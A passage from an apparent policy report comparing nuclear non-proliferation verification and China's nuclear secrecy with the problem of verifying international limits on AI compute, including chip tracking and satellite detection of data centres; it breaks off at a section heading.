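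Euratom's inspectors were easier to trust than purely national ones because they came from several countries, some of which had their own reasons to watch West Germany. A Chinese agency inspecting Chinese data centres would give Washington no comparable reassurance, nor would an American agency inspecting American data centres give Beijing any.

All members without nuclear weapons were also promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament. The treaty was initially limited to 25 years, as West Germany and Italy had wanted, rather than running indefinitely. It is hard to tell how much each concession mattered, because West Germany and Japan also depended on the United States for military protection and for much of their enriched uranium. Neither obtained equal inspection, but both settled for less burdensome inspections.

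The fear that inspectors would spy looks exaggerated in hindsight. In the best-known theft of enrichment technology, an employee, A. Q. Khan, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor to Pakistan in the 1970s. Nobody has publicly traced a comparable theft to an IAEA inspector, though the limits on inspectors may be part of the reason.

### Brazil's covered centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil tested how little a state could show IAEA inspectors by hiding centrifuges behind panels at Resende, an enrichment plant it was completing near Rio de Janeiro. Its navy had developed the centrifuges. Brazil said they used an unusual magnetic bearing and that a competitor could learn valuable details just by seeing them.

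The IAEA wanted to rule out hidden pipes through which the operator could feed in undeclared uranium or remove highly enriched product. Brazil had run a secret military nuclear programme until about 1990, so its assurances alone were not enough. Some outside analysts suspected that the panels were there to hide evidence of foreign technology. After months of dispute, the two sides agreed in late 2004 that Brazil would cover less of the equipment. Inspectors could then see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves.

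Inspectors could verify Brazil's enrichment without seeing the secret parts of its centrifuges because most of the evidence they needed was in the pipes. Brazil's treatment was still unusual, since the main owners of centrifuge technology had worked out an arrangement in the early 1980s that let inspectors enter the halls containing the machines at short notice. The timing was also awkward because the IAEA was then investigating Iran's enrichment programme, and Iran could demand any privilege given to Brazil.

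For compute, the nearest equivalent to the pipes is the number of chips entering and leaving a data centre, and the nearest to the centrifuges is a developer's training methods. If a treaty capped the number of chips held, inspectors would have little need to look at the training. The comparison is imperfect because the chips' layout and connections can also be valuable secrets.

Brazil now faces a similar problem with the nuclear-powered submarine it is building. INFCIRC/153 lets a state remove nuclear material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine's reactor. The state must tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the material, but does not have to disclose classified information about how it uses it. Brazil is negotiating special procedures with the IAEA, Argentina and the two countries' shared inspection agency. The procedures are meant to protect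 the submarine's secrets while preserving some verification.

A compute agreement could treat military data centres in the same way, with a declared number of chips and no access to the buildings. That would protect the most sensitive sites, but each government would have to trust its rival's number or estimate it through its own monitoring. This gap in verification has mattered little for the NPT so far because no state without nuclear weapons has put a nuclear submarine into service with a reactor of its own, but it would exist in a compute quota from the first day.

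### The uneven spread of the Additional Protocol

Restricting inspectors to declared material made safeguards tolerable but also easier to evade. Before 1991, Iraq worked secretly on enrichment, partly at a site where IAEA inspectors regularly visited declared reactors. In response, the IAEA adopted the model Additional Protocol in 1997. The protocol also requires a state to declare activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more locations, often with a day's notice or less, and can take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. The host state may still protect commercial secrets during these visits.

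NPT members do not have to accept the Additional Protocol. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol. Most of the other 47 have little or no nuclear material, with important exceptions. According to IAEA (2020), Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had not signed a protocol by the end of 2019. Brazil has linked further obligations to disarmament by the nuclear powers, and Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the NPT. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol provisionally from 2016, but stopped in February 2021.

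In a state without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can normally conclude only that declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The protocol lets the agency try to reach a "broader conclusion" that the state has no undeclared material either, but this takes years. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the IAEA had drawn that conclusion for 75 states in its latest report and was still evaluating another 63 that had the necessary agreements.

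States that had accepted one unequal obligation were therefore free to refuse the next, and some cited the original inequality as their reason. If a compute agreement at first allowed inspections only at declared data centres, a government that later wanted to search for undeclared ones might have nothing left to offer in return. The original agreement would probably have to include the right to visit suspicious sites.

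### China's route into the treaty

China denounced the NPT in 1968 as a scheme by the United States and the Soviet Union to preserve their nuclear monopoly. Yet the treaty would not have disarmed China or required inspection of its industry, because China had tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to qualify as one of the five nuclear powers. China objected to a system that two hostile superpowers had designed and that gave other countries an inferior position, and exempting China from inspection did not address that objection.

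Beijing's position softened as it opened its economy and sought foreign nuclear technology. It joined the IAEA in 1984, signed a voluntary offer agreement in 1988 and acceded to the NPT in March 1992. By then the Cold War had ended, France was about to join and China wanted to repair its foreign relations after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. China joined as a recognised nuclear power, so it has never accepted the inspections that Germany and Japan accepted. It brought an Additional Protocol into force in 2002, before any of the other four recognised nuclear powers, but that protocol gives inspectors none of the wider access in the model version. China's secrecy about its nuclear weapons is a separate policy, and the treaty does little to restrict it.

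China now presents itself as a defender of the treaty's safeguards, and has been especially critical of the plan for Australia to get nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. At the IAEA's General Conference in 2025, China's representative demanded the "highest non-proliferation standards" for the project and called for discussions based on equality and mutual respect. At a treaty meeting the same year, a large group of developing countries asked all five nuclear powers, including China, to accept comprehensive safeguards themselves.

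China's conduct since 1992 shows that it can live with an unequal treaty that favours it, but gives little reason to infer that it would accept one that favours others. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao, 2016), a collection of essays mostly by Chinese experts, gives a more specific reason for doubt. Chinese strategists pay close attention to "technical lagging", the danger of another country mastering a military technology that China has not. China often develops such technology to learn how it works, without necessarily deploying it. By this reasoning, Beijing might object less to a smaller quota that still let Chinese developers build the most advanced systems than to one that kept them permanently a generation behind.

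### Allies, neutrals and rivals

West Germany and Japan could accept inspection and forgo nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them with its own. American access to information about their civil industries worried them for commercial rather than military reasons. China has no such relationship with the United States, so it would also have to weigh the military risk of admitting American inspectors.

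Some states accepted inspections without allied protection. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral and had both considered building nuclear weapons, yet they accepted comprehensive safeguards. Argentina and Brazil were regional rivals, and since the early 1990s they have inspected each other through a joint agency. Their arrangement is the most encouraging nuclear precedent for rivals who want to verify a limit, but their obligations are equal and neither was preparing for a serious war with the other.

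States with more dangerous rivals have been less willing to accept the treaty's unequal inspection burden. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iran remains a member, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked its enrichment facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, Iran's conditions for resuming cooperation included respect for the safety of its nuclear facilities and scientists. A year after the attacks, the European Union reported that the IAEA still could not verify Iran's previously declared highly enriched uranium.

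There were strong grounds to suspect Iran. The IAEA had found unexplained uranium particles at undeclared sites, one of them reportedly a warehouse, and its board had found that Iran was not cooperating as its agreement required. But admitting inspectors did not protect Iran's facilities from attack, which matters to a state considering inspections by a stronger rival. The published record does not establish that the attackers used information from IAEA inspections, and they had extensive intelligence of their own.

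India's later arrangement may be closer to what a large power would accept. India had long condemned the NPT as discriminatory. In 2008, supplier countries agreed to sell it nuclear fuel and reactors in return for more inspections, at civil facilities that India chose. India did not have to accept the status of a state that must have no nuclear weapons. It kept its military facilities closed to inspectors, and its Additional Protocol, like China's, does not include the wider access.

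### Where the nuclear model fits compute

The NPT limits states without nuclear weapons to zero bombs and sets no ceiling for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors in the United States or China therefore have no limit to verify, and their visits are mainly a gesture of fairness. A compute quota would limit both states. If inspectors could count only the follower's chips, the follower would have to trust the leader or rely on unilateral monitoring. Letting inspectors into a few data centres of the leader's choice would not solve this, because the follower would need confidence in the leader's national total.

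The burden could still be unequal under an equal rule, because the leader has more chips. A system that inspected a fixed share of each state's compute would put more inspectors in the leader's data centres than in the follower's. This would reverse the pattern of the NPT, in which the states with the most powerful weapons admit the fewest inspectors.

Several of the NPT's technical rules would transfer well. Nuclear inspectors often have to measure powders and liquids, where small errors add up. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors could measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's usual standard of 8 kg each. Inspectors at a declared data centre, however, could in principle count the chips exactly.

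INFCIRC/153 also shows how to exempt small holdings without creating a large loophole. A state may ask the IAEA to exempt up to a kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent, but that limit applies to the whole country, not to each site. A compute agreement could similarly exempt universities and small firms from inspection. If the exemption were 1,000 chips per building, a state could put 1,000 chips in each of 200 buildings and hide 200,000. A national limit on exempt chips would prohibit this, though inspectors would still need a way to detect violations.

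Finding undeclared sites would be harder for chips than for nuclear material. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth years later, as they did in Iran, but a chip that has left a warehouse leaves no comparable trace. The nuclear model is therefore strongest for checking declared facilities, which was already the easier part of compute verification.

### Proposals for an NPT for AI

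Many people, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, called for an IAEA for AI in 2023. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield makes a more detailed proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). His International AI Agency would set safety standards for the most advanced models, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits. It would begin by comparing companies' published policies with what they do, then add remote monitoring, and eventually try out inspections of data centres.

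A Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield calls an NPT for AI, would support the agency. A state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its system for regulating AI. Access to chips would be the incentive to comply, as access to nuclear technology is under the NPT. The agreement would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity. Later stages would add records of who has held each chip, random audits and security features on the chips.

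Belfield answers several objections to the nuclear comparison. Critics say that governments do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on those of nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that testing models will produce evidence on which they can agree. Critics also object that software is intangible, and Belfield answers that training an advanced model still requires enormous physical installations. Belfield adds that only one to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips, whereas each item of nuclear equipment that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This concentration helps in controlling exports from the United States and its allies, but it helps less in checking chips that China makes itself. The plan also assumes that advanced AI will continue to need very large amounts of compute.

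Belfield's proposal does not set a compute quota for either the United States or China. China would start as an importer that had to earn certification. The proposal builds its chip agreement on existing American export controls and adds a joint project, run by the United States and its allies, to develop advanced AI. Agreements with adversaries come in the project's last phase. China could see this as much like the treaty it denounced in 1968, except that it would now be among the states awaiting approval instead of the five with privileges. Access to foreign chips is a strong incentive while Chinese production is so far behind Nvidia's, but it would weaken as that gap closed.

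Belfield discusses a less intrusive alternative, which Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. An international organisation, similar to the one that oversees civil aviation, would certify countries' regulation instead of inspecting individual companies and data centres. Chinese regulators would do the inspections in China, which would make the plan easier for Beijing to accept. But Washington would have to take those regulators' word, which is not enough for a quota between rivals.

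China could instead be a founding power, with the same standing as the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT because both wanted to prevent West Germany and others from acquiring the bomb, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Washington and Beijing might jointly restrict and inspect the compute of third countries for similar reasons. Such a treaty would probably be the closest AI equivalent of the NPT, but it would not verify the ratio of American to Chinese compute. The Cold War superpowers had to negotiate limits on their own weapons separately, in the SALT talks.

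## How does China use secrecy about its nuclear forces?

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, and the NPT does not require it to. For most of its nuclear history, China's missiles were so few and so poorly protected that it could not be sure any would survive an American or Soviet attack. It relied on its enemies being unsure they could destroy them all. This is an example of strategic opacity, which means deliberately keeping the size, location or quality of a capability secret in order to deter or bargain. The same reasoning may not apply to compute, but the nuclear case shows how Beijing weighs the risks of disclosure.

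### Deterrence through doubt

Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who now teaches international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has explained the reasoning in several works. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) begins with the Cold War idea of assured retaliation, meaning that some weapons would survive even a surprise attack and be used to retaliate. A state can achieve this in four ways: by building so many weapons that some are bound to survive, keeping a very quiet submarine at sea at all times, holding missiles in silos ready to launch on warning of an attack, or keeping mobile missiles moving at random.

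In 2013 China's mobile missiles normally stayed in garrisons, which an enemy might find, and crews could fire them only from sites surveyed beforehand. But China had "first-strike uncertainty", which Wu defines as the probability that a state that attacks first will suffer nuclear retaliation. An attacker might not know how many missiles China had or where they were, and might be unable to destroy those in tunnels or behind mountains. During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied forces carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and there is no evidence that they destroyed any mobile launchers.

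Suppose an attacker has located 20 Chinese missiles and expects to destroy each with a probability of 95 per cent. If the results are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. Suppose there is also an even chance that China has other missiles in unknown places, which would survive. The chance that none survives then halves to about 18 per cent, and the risk of retaliation rises from about 64 to 82 per cent.

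A state with a small arsenal has more reason to hide it as its rival's weapons become more accurate. If the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 20 known missiles, it would have an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all. The possibility of hidden missiles would cut that to 41 per cent, raising the risk of retaliation from 18 to 59 per cent.

Wu addresses how much doubt is enough to deter an attack by quoting McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, who said that an attacker would need to destroy very nearly 100 per cent of its enemy's weapons to be safe. The American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States could destroy China's whole nuclear force and use that ability to coerce Beijing, but Wu replies that they assumed perfect American intelligence.

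*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) later tested China's position with a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. According to *Merits of Uncertainty*, the Belfer Center's summary of a talk Wu gave on this research, China also put political control of its weapons ahead of their ability to survive. Nobody attacked China in those years, which fits Wu's theory but does not prove it, since Moscow and Washington had other reasons to hold back.

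Wu also believes that secrecy can make a crisis less dangerous. Each government knows the weaknesses of its own forces but tends to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate, so both are cautious. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the numbers and coordinates of their missiles under their later treaties. They could accept the risk of disclosure because each had so many missiles.

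### What to hide and what to show

This reasoning does not justify keeping everything secret. In a chapter on transparency in Li and Zhao's edited collection, Wu distinguishes facts that would help an attacker from those that would not.

| Information | Effect of disclosure on China's deterrent, according to Wu |
|---|---|
| Exact number of weapons | Harmful, because a rival could use it to plan a disarming strike |
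| Places where China stores or deploys them | Harmful, for the same reason |
| Precise range and accuracy | Harmful, because rivals could adapt their war plans |
| Trajectory and guidance system | Harmful, because rivals could design countermeasures |
| Rough size of the arsenal | Harmless, because it is too vague to help an attacker |
| Names and flight tests of new missiles | Possibly helpful, because they show that China could retaliate |

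Revealing where missiles are is obviously dangerous, but the danger of revealing exactly how many there are depends on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker has found 20 missiles and China announces that it has 20, the attacker learns that it has found them all. If China announces 30, the attacker learns that it hasn't found ten of them, which should deter it more than doubt would. Britain and France can publish their missile numbers because they keep their submarines' positions secret. But if a state published its numbers only when they were impressive, rivals would take any later silence as a sign of weakness. So a state that has been weak, or expects to be, has a reason never to publish them.

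China does show new missiles in public. It first displayed its nuclear missiles at a parade in 1984, then again in 1999, 2009 and 2015, though television commentators did not name the models until 2009. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, notes that the September 2025 parade was the first to include land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear weapons together. In September 2024 China also gave the United States, France and some other countries advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, but it did not notify Japan or the Philippines.

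Other information gets out by accident. In 2010 a local news report about officials greeting newly arrived troops in Guangdong revealed that a missile brigade had moved there. In 2014 a progress report on a provincial environmental agency's website mentioned the DF-41, a long-range missile that China had not yet acknowledged. The page soon became inaccessible. Wu complains that such leaks confuse foreigners and earn China no credit for openness. Wu wants the government to ban them and publish more through official channels.

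### The official position

China set out its basic position on openness in a 1991 paper for the United Nations Disarmament Commission and has changed it little since. The central principle is "undiminished security for all", which means that no country should have to become less safe to become more open. China also holds that each country should choose its own measures voluntarily, according to its circumstances. Chinese officials argue that strong countries should disclose more than weak ones, because openness exposes weak countries' vulnerabilities.

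Beijing considers openness about intentions more important than openness about weapons. Since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin called this promise "'transparency' of the most practical meaning", according to the Global Times' *Japan hypocritical, contradictory over nuclear disarmament* (2022). Western analysts usually reply that a government can misrepresent its intentions or change them overnight, whereas armed forces take years to change. A promise also does little to reassure a rival that doubts it, and inspectors cannot verify a plan for a future war.

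In 2020, as the first Trump administration was pressing China to join arms control talks, Fu Cong, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, defended secrecy about warhead numbers. Lo's *American hostility means China can't come clean on its nuclear arsenal* quotes Fu as saying that China needed "a certain degree of ambiguity" to keep its nuclear strategy effective, especially because the United States was hostile and had about 6,000 warheads. Fu said China would join the talks only if Washington committed to cutting its arsenal to about China's level. Ambiguity thus has a bargaining use as well as a military one, since China can make openness conditional on US concessions.

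The government repeated these principles in November 2025 in its first white paper on arms control for 20 years. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025), by an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that the Chinese text still makes transparency voluntary and puts intentions and policies first. The English text in China Daily claims that China has the "most stable, consistent and predictable nuclear policy" of any nuclear power. Rust argues that a sudden end to secrecy would not necessarily have been good news, because it could have meant China was abandoning its defensive posture.

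In its April 2026 report to the NPT review conference, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that the country practises "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security". Under this wording, Beijing decides what would compromise its security, so it could justify almost any degree of secrecy.

### When China was more open

In the 1980s and 1990s, China showed American experts far more than it does now. Scientists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories exchanged visits. According to Wu's chapter, Americans saw almost all of China's nuclear weapons research and development facilities, as well as its test sites, and talked to the weapons' designers. The Chinese knew that the visitors included intelligence officers and would learn a great deal.

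The exchanges stopped after a committee of the US Congress published the Cox Report in 1999. The report accused China of stealing American designs for thermonuclear warheads, which Beijing denied. American attempts to revive the exchanges have failed. Wu takes this as evidence that China's openness depends on trust between the two governments. When they trusted each other, China let in people it knew to be spies, even though its arsenal was smaller and easier to destroy than it is today.

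The strategic situation changed as well as the level of trust. In the 1980s China and the United States were close to being allies against the Soviet Union, so China had less to fear from what the Americans learned. But the exchanges continued for several years after the Soviet Union collapsed, so this cannot be the whole explanation. China may also have wanted access to American expertise, which is a more innocent version of what the Cox Report alleged.

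Two other developments only partly fit Wu's argument. China was more cautious than the United States about on-site inspections during negotiations of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. After the talks, according to Wu, Chinese officials and companies welcomed inspections, while the US Senate placed restrictions on them when it ratified the chemical treaty. China therefore seems able to accept inspectors under a treaty it helped to write, even without much trust in Washington. The second development is that China has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the IAEA since 2017. Relations with the United States have worsened since then, but China may have stopped reporting because it has more to hide, as it has also been building reactors and reprocessing plants that could supply plutonium for weapons.

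### The costs of secrecy

A rival that cannot see an arsenal may assume the worst and build more weapons. Cheng finds that uncertainty has led some American officials to assume that China has given up its no-first-use policy and wants as many weapons as the United States. Cheng considers neither the most likely explanation.

American forecasts of the size of China's nuclear arsenal have been both too high and too low. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) of the Federation of American Scientists report that the US Defense Intelligence Agency predicted in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 the agency predicted over 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. The Pentagon then expected the arsenal to at least double within a decade, but two years later its estimate had already passed 400. In 2022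 it projected 1,500 warheads by 2035, but its reports have omitted that figure since 2023.

Recent underestimates have strengthened the pessimists' case. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that China had outpaced every previous American estimate. In fact, China did not outpace the forecasts made in 1984 and 1999. Senator Tom Cotton argued that it was "fair to assume that China will move even faster" than the Pentagon expected.

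China's new missile silos show how secrecy can protect an arsenal but also provoke a rival. China has been building 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three northern desert areas, and the Pentagon believes that more than 100 of them hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues studied images from several satellite companies but saw no widespread loading. An attacker that does not know which silos are full has to aim at all of them. At two warheads per silo, that would take 640 warheads, about 40 per cent of the 1,550 that the New START treaty with Russia allowed the United States to deploy. The empty silos would work as decoys, but they also give the United States a reason to deploy more warheads. Wu (2025) reports in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that American strategists are discussing such an increase, and expects that Russia would probably follow.

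Wu's chapter calls it irresponsible to infer a huge hidden programme from secrecy alone, because the amount of plutonium and highly enriched uranium a country has produced limits how many warheads it can make. In 2016 Wu thought the limit was a few hundred and rejected claims of thousands. The argument was sound against those claims, but it did not rule out rapid growth. According to estimates from 2023, China's stocks could support about 1,000 warheads. Two new reactors could add more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, although China insists they are civilian.

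### Habit, politics and Chinese critics

Deterrence explains only part of China's secrecy. By Wu's analysis, China could safely publish a rough total, yet it has never done so. Wu attributes part of the secrecy to habits formed when the young People's Republic faced nuclear threats and classified everything military. For years the government kept the address of its missile force's headquarters off every map, even though it had taken foreign leaders there. Officials find it easy to classify information and hard to release it, partly because no department benefits from disclosure. The navy let the Russian public aboard the destroyer *Guangzhou* in 2007 but did not let Chinese citizens aboard until 2010, so the delay cannot have been meant to keep the ship from foreign spies.

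Domestic politics may have become more important to China's nuclear secrecy under Xi Jinping. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, whose work Cheng summarises, argues that Xi relies on a closed circle of loyal advisers and that this has reduced discussion of nuclear policy inside China. In May 2026, Semafor cited Zhao as saying that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy. A government might exclude its own experts to prevent leaks or to avoid criticism.

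Secrecy can also conceal failures from a country's leaders. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that did not open properly. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably because crews were repairing the lids. Officers responsible for such faults had personal reasons to prefer secrecy, like the Soviet generals who feared that inspectors would see their disorganised divisions.

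Some Chinese scholars want more openness and have proposed measures that would not reveal where missiles are. Yang Chengjun, whose views Wu's chapter summarises, argues that excessive secrecy reflects a lack of confidence. Yang also argues that developing countries are so worried about Western intelligence that they mistake ordinary military contacts for threats to their secrets. Yang recommends academic exchanges, visits by senior officers, hotlines and joint exercises. Fan Jishe of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has suggested a white paper explaining why China limits its nuclear forces and what might change its policy.

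Wu went further and proposed that China announce that it had no more than 300 or 500 warheads, name all its nuclear weapons, confirm that it had stopped producing material for them and disclose most of its missile tests. If Beijing had announced a ceiling of 500 in 2016, it would since have had to break its promise or build fewer weapons. A government that wants to keep its options open may therefore avoid announcing even a harmless number.

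Other Chinese scholars doubt that openness would bring any reward. Guo Rui found that Western media gave China more credit for military transparency when their home countries were friendlier to China, regardless of how much its transparency had improved. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng argue that Washington gains most when a rival refuses its demands for transparency, because it can then discredit the rival and justify containing it. People who doubt that openness is rewarded will see little point in partial disclosure.

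### Does a larger arsenal need less secrecy?

Li Bin, a physicist and arms control expert who co-edited the collection, predicted that China would become more open as its forces became harder to destroy. Li expected the forces to depend on ambiguity about the weapons' location instead of their number. Li also thought that globalisation, the internet and commercial satellite images would make some forms of secrecy pointless.

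The arsenal has since grown greatly. Wu cites figures of about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025, and Kristensen and colleagues estimated about 620 in July 2026. The Pentagon put the total in the low 600s at the end of 2024 and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen's team can match the Pentagon's figure only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos, so its estimate of 620 partly depends on what the Pentagon reports. China has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, including silos, and may have assigned missiles to more than 300 of them. It keeps nearly all its warheads away from the launchers in peacetime, so the locations of its warhead stores are also valuable secrets.

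The earlier calculation shows what a larger force changes.

| Missiles the attacker has located | Chance of destroying each | Chance that none survives | The same, with an even chance of hidden missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 18% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 18% |
| 300 | 99% | 5% | 2.5% |

If China had 100 missiles and an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, China would be almost certain to retaliate whether or not it had more, so secrecy about numbers would add practically nothing. But if the attacker's chance of destroying each missile rose to 99 per cent, 100 missiles would deter no better than 20 would at 95 per cent. The attacker would also have some hope of shooting down the few that survived. An attacker is likely to destroy mobile missiles only if it knows where they are, so secrecy about location remains useful however many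 China has.

China no longer hides the locations of all its missiles. In 2013 Wu observed that Google Earth users could see American and Russian silos but not Chinese ones. Today anyone with commercial satellite images can find the three new silo fields, where the silos are about three kilometres apart. The government has barely acknowledged building them. China has exposed these locations but kept the number of missiles ambiguous, since outsiders can't see what is in the silos. This is almost the reverse of what Li predicted.

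Submarines would fit Li's prediction better, because their number can be public while their positions stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025) estimated that Chinese submarines were on continuous patrol with nuclear weapons aboard, but could not hit the continental United States from their usual waters. The Pentagon believes they all now carry a longer-range missile. The federation's 2026 estimate is more cautious about whether the submarines carry warheads, noting that some American officials say they do but that nobody has confirmed it.

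Experts disagree about whether China can now be confident of retaliating. Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not destroy all the launchers China keeps in tunnels scattered across its mountains. Wu reports that Chinese nuclear specialists still worry about the future because the United States is improving its missile defences and its ability to attack missiles. Both views could be right, since the first concerns China's present force and the second concerns what American weapons may be able to do later.

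In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu (2025) traces China's heavy secrecy to its long experience as the weaker side, and argues that the country's growing capabilities now challenge this tradition. Wu wants Beijing to give more weight to reassuring rivals and reducing the risk of war. Washington could help by limiting its own weapons and missile defences and accepting that each country is vulnerable to the other. In *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, Rust (2025) agrees that greater confidence could make China more willing to reassure others, but does not expect a breakthrough soon.

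So far China has changed its forces much more than its policy on disclosure. It may be waiting to disclose more until it feels secure, or it may have reasons for secrecy that more missiles will not remove. It is hard to tell which, because the United States is planning a larger missile defence system, the "Golden Dome", and discussing more warheads, which could keep China from feeling secure. American officials cite China's secrecy as a reason to prepare for the worst, and Chinese officials defend that secrecy by pointing to the American preparations.

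## How much AI compute could a state see or miss without inspections?

Satellites show where China has built its new missile silos but not which of them hold missiles, and they can likewise show a data centre but not the chips inside it. Analysts can usually find a very large AI data centre and estimate its computing power from outside, but a small one looks like an ordinary building. To estimate how much compute a rival is hiding, a government therefore has to combine satellite images with chip records, electricity data and human sources. Without inspections, the United States might miss several hundred thousand H100-equivalents in China. China might miss even more in the United States, though they would be a much smaller share of the American total.

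### Chip production and sales records

Counting chips as companies make and sell them gives the most complete picture, because there are few companies to watch. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government can count chips using company accounts and customs records, without the consent of the state that ends up with the chips. The count includes chips in data centres of any size.

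*How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. It divides enforcement into the tasks of keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. For each task, it examines how small a facility can be before the available methods fail. The search for undeclared chips fails first as facilities get smaller, because the other tasks concern chips that inspectors already know about.

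*How to Catch a GPU* takes its chip count from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. These are probably H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI put 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which implies a similar total. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper estimates that researchers could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, and treats that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The million is a judgement about how much more could be traced, so the true figure could be several times larger or smaller.

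It is also easier to find a chip's owner than its location. The same paper notes that Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* nevertheless recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of about 5,000. If every new chip went into a monitored facility, governments would need to search only for chips made before the agreement.

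### Satellite images

Data centres are visible from above mainly because they produce heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers. That much cooling looks odd on a small building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

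The table gives the ratings in *How to Catch a GPU* for facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Sizes are in H100-equivalents.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | None |
| Images from aircraft | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails | The other state's airspace |
| Electricity records | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails | Cooperation of power companies |

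The paper rates all three methods as only partly effective at detecting a deliberately hidden facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and ineffective at detecting one of 10,000. It considers hiding the larger facility difficult but does not rule it out.

The limit of 10,000 rests on one piece of open research, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four misses are too few to fix the boundary precisely, and intelligence agencies may have better images and more analysts. Civilian researchers usually look for larger sites, which are easier to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centres with no obvious signature. Its studies of a site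 in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis found that company announcements did not always match the construction visible from space, so images can correct a company's account of what it has built.

Satellites reveal heat rather than compute, so the smallest amount of compute they can detect depends on how efficient the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 1,200 H100-equivalents for each megawatt its computing equipment uses, while Huawei Horinger, the Inner Mongolian site described earlier, has about 480. A 10-megawatt site could therefore hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency but only about 4,800 at Horinger's. This makes a given amount of compute easier to spot when it runs on China's own chips than when it runs on smuggled Nvidia chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance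 per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, which would let a 10-megawatt site hold about four times as much compute after three years.

### Electricity data

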